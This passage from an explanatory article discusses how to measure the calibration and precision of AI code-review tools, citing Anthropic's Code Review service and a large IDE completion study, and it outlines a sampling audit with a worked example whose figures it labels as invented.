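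In March 2026, Anthropic launched a more thorough reviewer that runs on its own servers. According to the current documentation, also titled *Code Review*, several agents search for different kinds of problems, and a verification step then checks each candidate "against actual code behavior" to remove false positives. This is a form of meta-verification, although the documentation doesn't specify whether the step runs the code or only reasons about it. On average, a review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

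The service gives no numerical confidence for its findings. It tags each one as "important", "nit" for a minor issue, or "pre-existing" for a bug that predates the pull request. Unlike the plugin's score, these tags separate a flaw's severity and age from whether it is real. A reader can open an explanation of how the service verified each finding. Without a confidence score, a team can measure the precision of each tag but can't check the calibration of individual findings.

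Anthropic's launch announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. Precision could still be below 99%, because engineers may have ignored some false findings without marking them. For example, if engineers rated 5% of the findings and marked 15% of those as incorrect, they would have marked only 0.75% of all findings as incorrect. Anthropic doesn't report how many findings the engineers rated.

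Anthropic's code review service now asks users to click a thumbs-up if a finding was useful and a thumbs-down if it was "wrong or noisy". Anthropic uses these reactions to tune the reviewer, which may help it post comments that people want, but a thumbs-down doesn't distinguish a real but trivial flaw from an invented one. A separate button for "real but not worth posting" would provide better labels.

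A local version of the reviewer lets programmers choose an effort level. At low and medium effort, it reports only its most confident findings, while higher levels also include less certain ones. This suggests that the reviewer roughly ranks its findings by confidence, but Anthropic doesn't publish the precision at each level.

### Calibration on 24 million code completions

The largest test of calibration with working programmers concerns code completion rather than flagged flaws. A completion model suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or dismisses it. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) studied 24.8 million suggestions from about 760,000 devices over six months. Programmers accepted 26% of them.

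The confidence score was the geometric mean of a suggestion's token probabilities. Koohestani and colleagues fitted one Platt curve for all users, then tested curves that they kept updating for each user, or for each user on each project. The Brier skill score compares each curve with a constant confidence equal to the acceptance rate, which the researchers updated over time for the personal curves.

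| Confidence score | ECE | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.301 | −0.558 |
| One general Platt curve | 0.092 | −0.015 |
| A curve for each user | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| A curve for each user and project | 0.068 | 0.013 |

Koohestani and colleagues conclude in their abstract that general Platt scaling didn't improve reliability on average, but their results are more mixed. The scaling reduced the expected calibration error by more than two thirds, but the scaled scores still predicted acceptance slightly worse than assigning every suggestion the average acceptance rate.

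Part of the remaining error may come from a mismatch in labels. Koohestani and colleagues fitted the general curve to about 20,000 test examples, using how closely each completion matched the original code, but tested it on whether programmers accepted suggestions. A programmer may accept code that differs from the original, or dismiss correct code because it arrived at a bad moment.

The personal curves were fitted to acceptance itself, and they worked better with more data. For curves fitted to individual users, the average skill score rose from 0.009 in the least active group to 0.024 in the most active. For curves fitted to each user on each project, the average was −0.040 in the least active group, so curves with too little data did worse than the constant prediction.

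Even the best of these skill scores is small. Personalising a critic's scores in the same way could also make them better at predicting a programmer's response but worse at estimating whether a flaw is real. If a programmer ignores every warning about rare inputs, for example, a curve fitted to that programmer's responses would give those warnings low scores even when they are right.

Koohestani and colleagues also asked programmers how to display confidence. Those they interviewed wanted explanations more than bare scores, and the study's overall results favoured coloured signals over numbers. Colours still need calibration. If a reviewer uses yellow for flags with a 40% to 70% chance of being real, somebody has to check that 40% to 70% of yellow flags are real.

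### An audit of shown and hidden flags

A company that runs a critic can test its confidence directly if it records every flag and score before any filter removes them. The audit could work as follows:

1. Split comments into individual flags and divide them into score ranges.
2. Draw the same number of flags at random from each range, including flags that the system hid.
3. Give experts the flag and the version of the code that the critic saw. Hide the score, the system's decision to show or hide the flag, and the author's response.
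4. Have the experts decide whether the flaw is real, using a failing test where possible. Ask about severity separately, and allow "cannot determine".
5. Compare the experts' findings with the scores, weighting each range by how many flags it contained.

Seeing the score or the author's response could sway the experts.

To estimate a share of real flags to within $h$ with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

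$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{h^2},$$

where $p$ is the expected share. The most demanding case is $p = 0.5$. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires 97 flags, and a margin of 5 points requires 385. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) used the 5-point standard when its researchers sampled 383 AI suggestions that programmers hadn't adopted, to find out why. That many flags would be enough for one overall share, but divided among five score ranges they would leave about 77 in each and a margin of 11 points.

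Suppose that a critic produced 20,000 flags in three months and showed those with scores of at least 0.60. The company checks 100 from each of five ranges, 500 in all, and gets these invented results:

| Score range | All flags | Mean score | Real flags among 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 6,000 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 4,000 | 0.30 | 20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3,000 | 0.50 | 45 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4,000 | 0.70 | 60 |
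| 0.8 to 1 | 3,000 | 0.90 | 82 |

Precision is 37% when each range is weighted by its number of flags. Pooling the 500 flags without weighting would give 43%, which is too high because the lowest range contains twice as many flags as the highest. About 69% of the flags that programmers saw were real, with a margin of 6 points. The hidden flags included an estimated 2,630 real flaws, 35% of those the critic found.

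The weighted expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.066. With 100 flags in each range, a perfectly calibrated critic would still have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, so not all of the 0.066 should count as miscalibration. It makes sense to report the margin of error for each range along with the ECE.

These margins also hold only if the flags are independent. Anthropic's service averages 7.5 findings on pull requests of more than 1,000 changed lines, so 500 flags could come from taking every flag in about 67 such pull requests. If flags in the same pull request had a correlation of 0.5, those 500 would give only about as much precision as 118 independent flags. Sampling flags individually from the full 20,000 largely avoids this problem.

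Separate results for each language need more checks. If Rust accounted for 5% of the sample, only 25 of the 500 flags would concern Rust, with a margin of about 20 points. Adding 75 Rust flags would reduce the margin to about 10 points, or somewhat more after weighting. Those 100 Rust flags would be enough to compare their mean score with the share that are real, but not to draw a full calibration curve. Getting 97 flags for each combination of five score ranges, three languages and three severity levels would take 4,365 checks.

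To report results by severity, the company should group flags by the severity the critic assigned. An invented flaw has no true severity for experts to rate, so grouping by their ratings would leave out the false flags and make every group's precision appear to be 100%.

The experts will also disagree on some flags, so a second expert should check a random 100 of the 575 without seeing the first expert's verdict. At 10 minutes a check, the whole audit would take about 113 hours. A company that can't spare that much time could start with 100 flags scored close to its cut-off, where an error in the score is most likely to change whether a programmer sees the flag.
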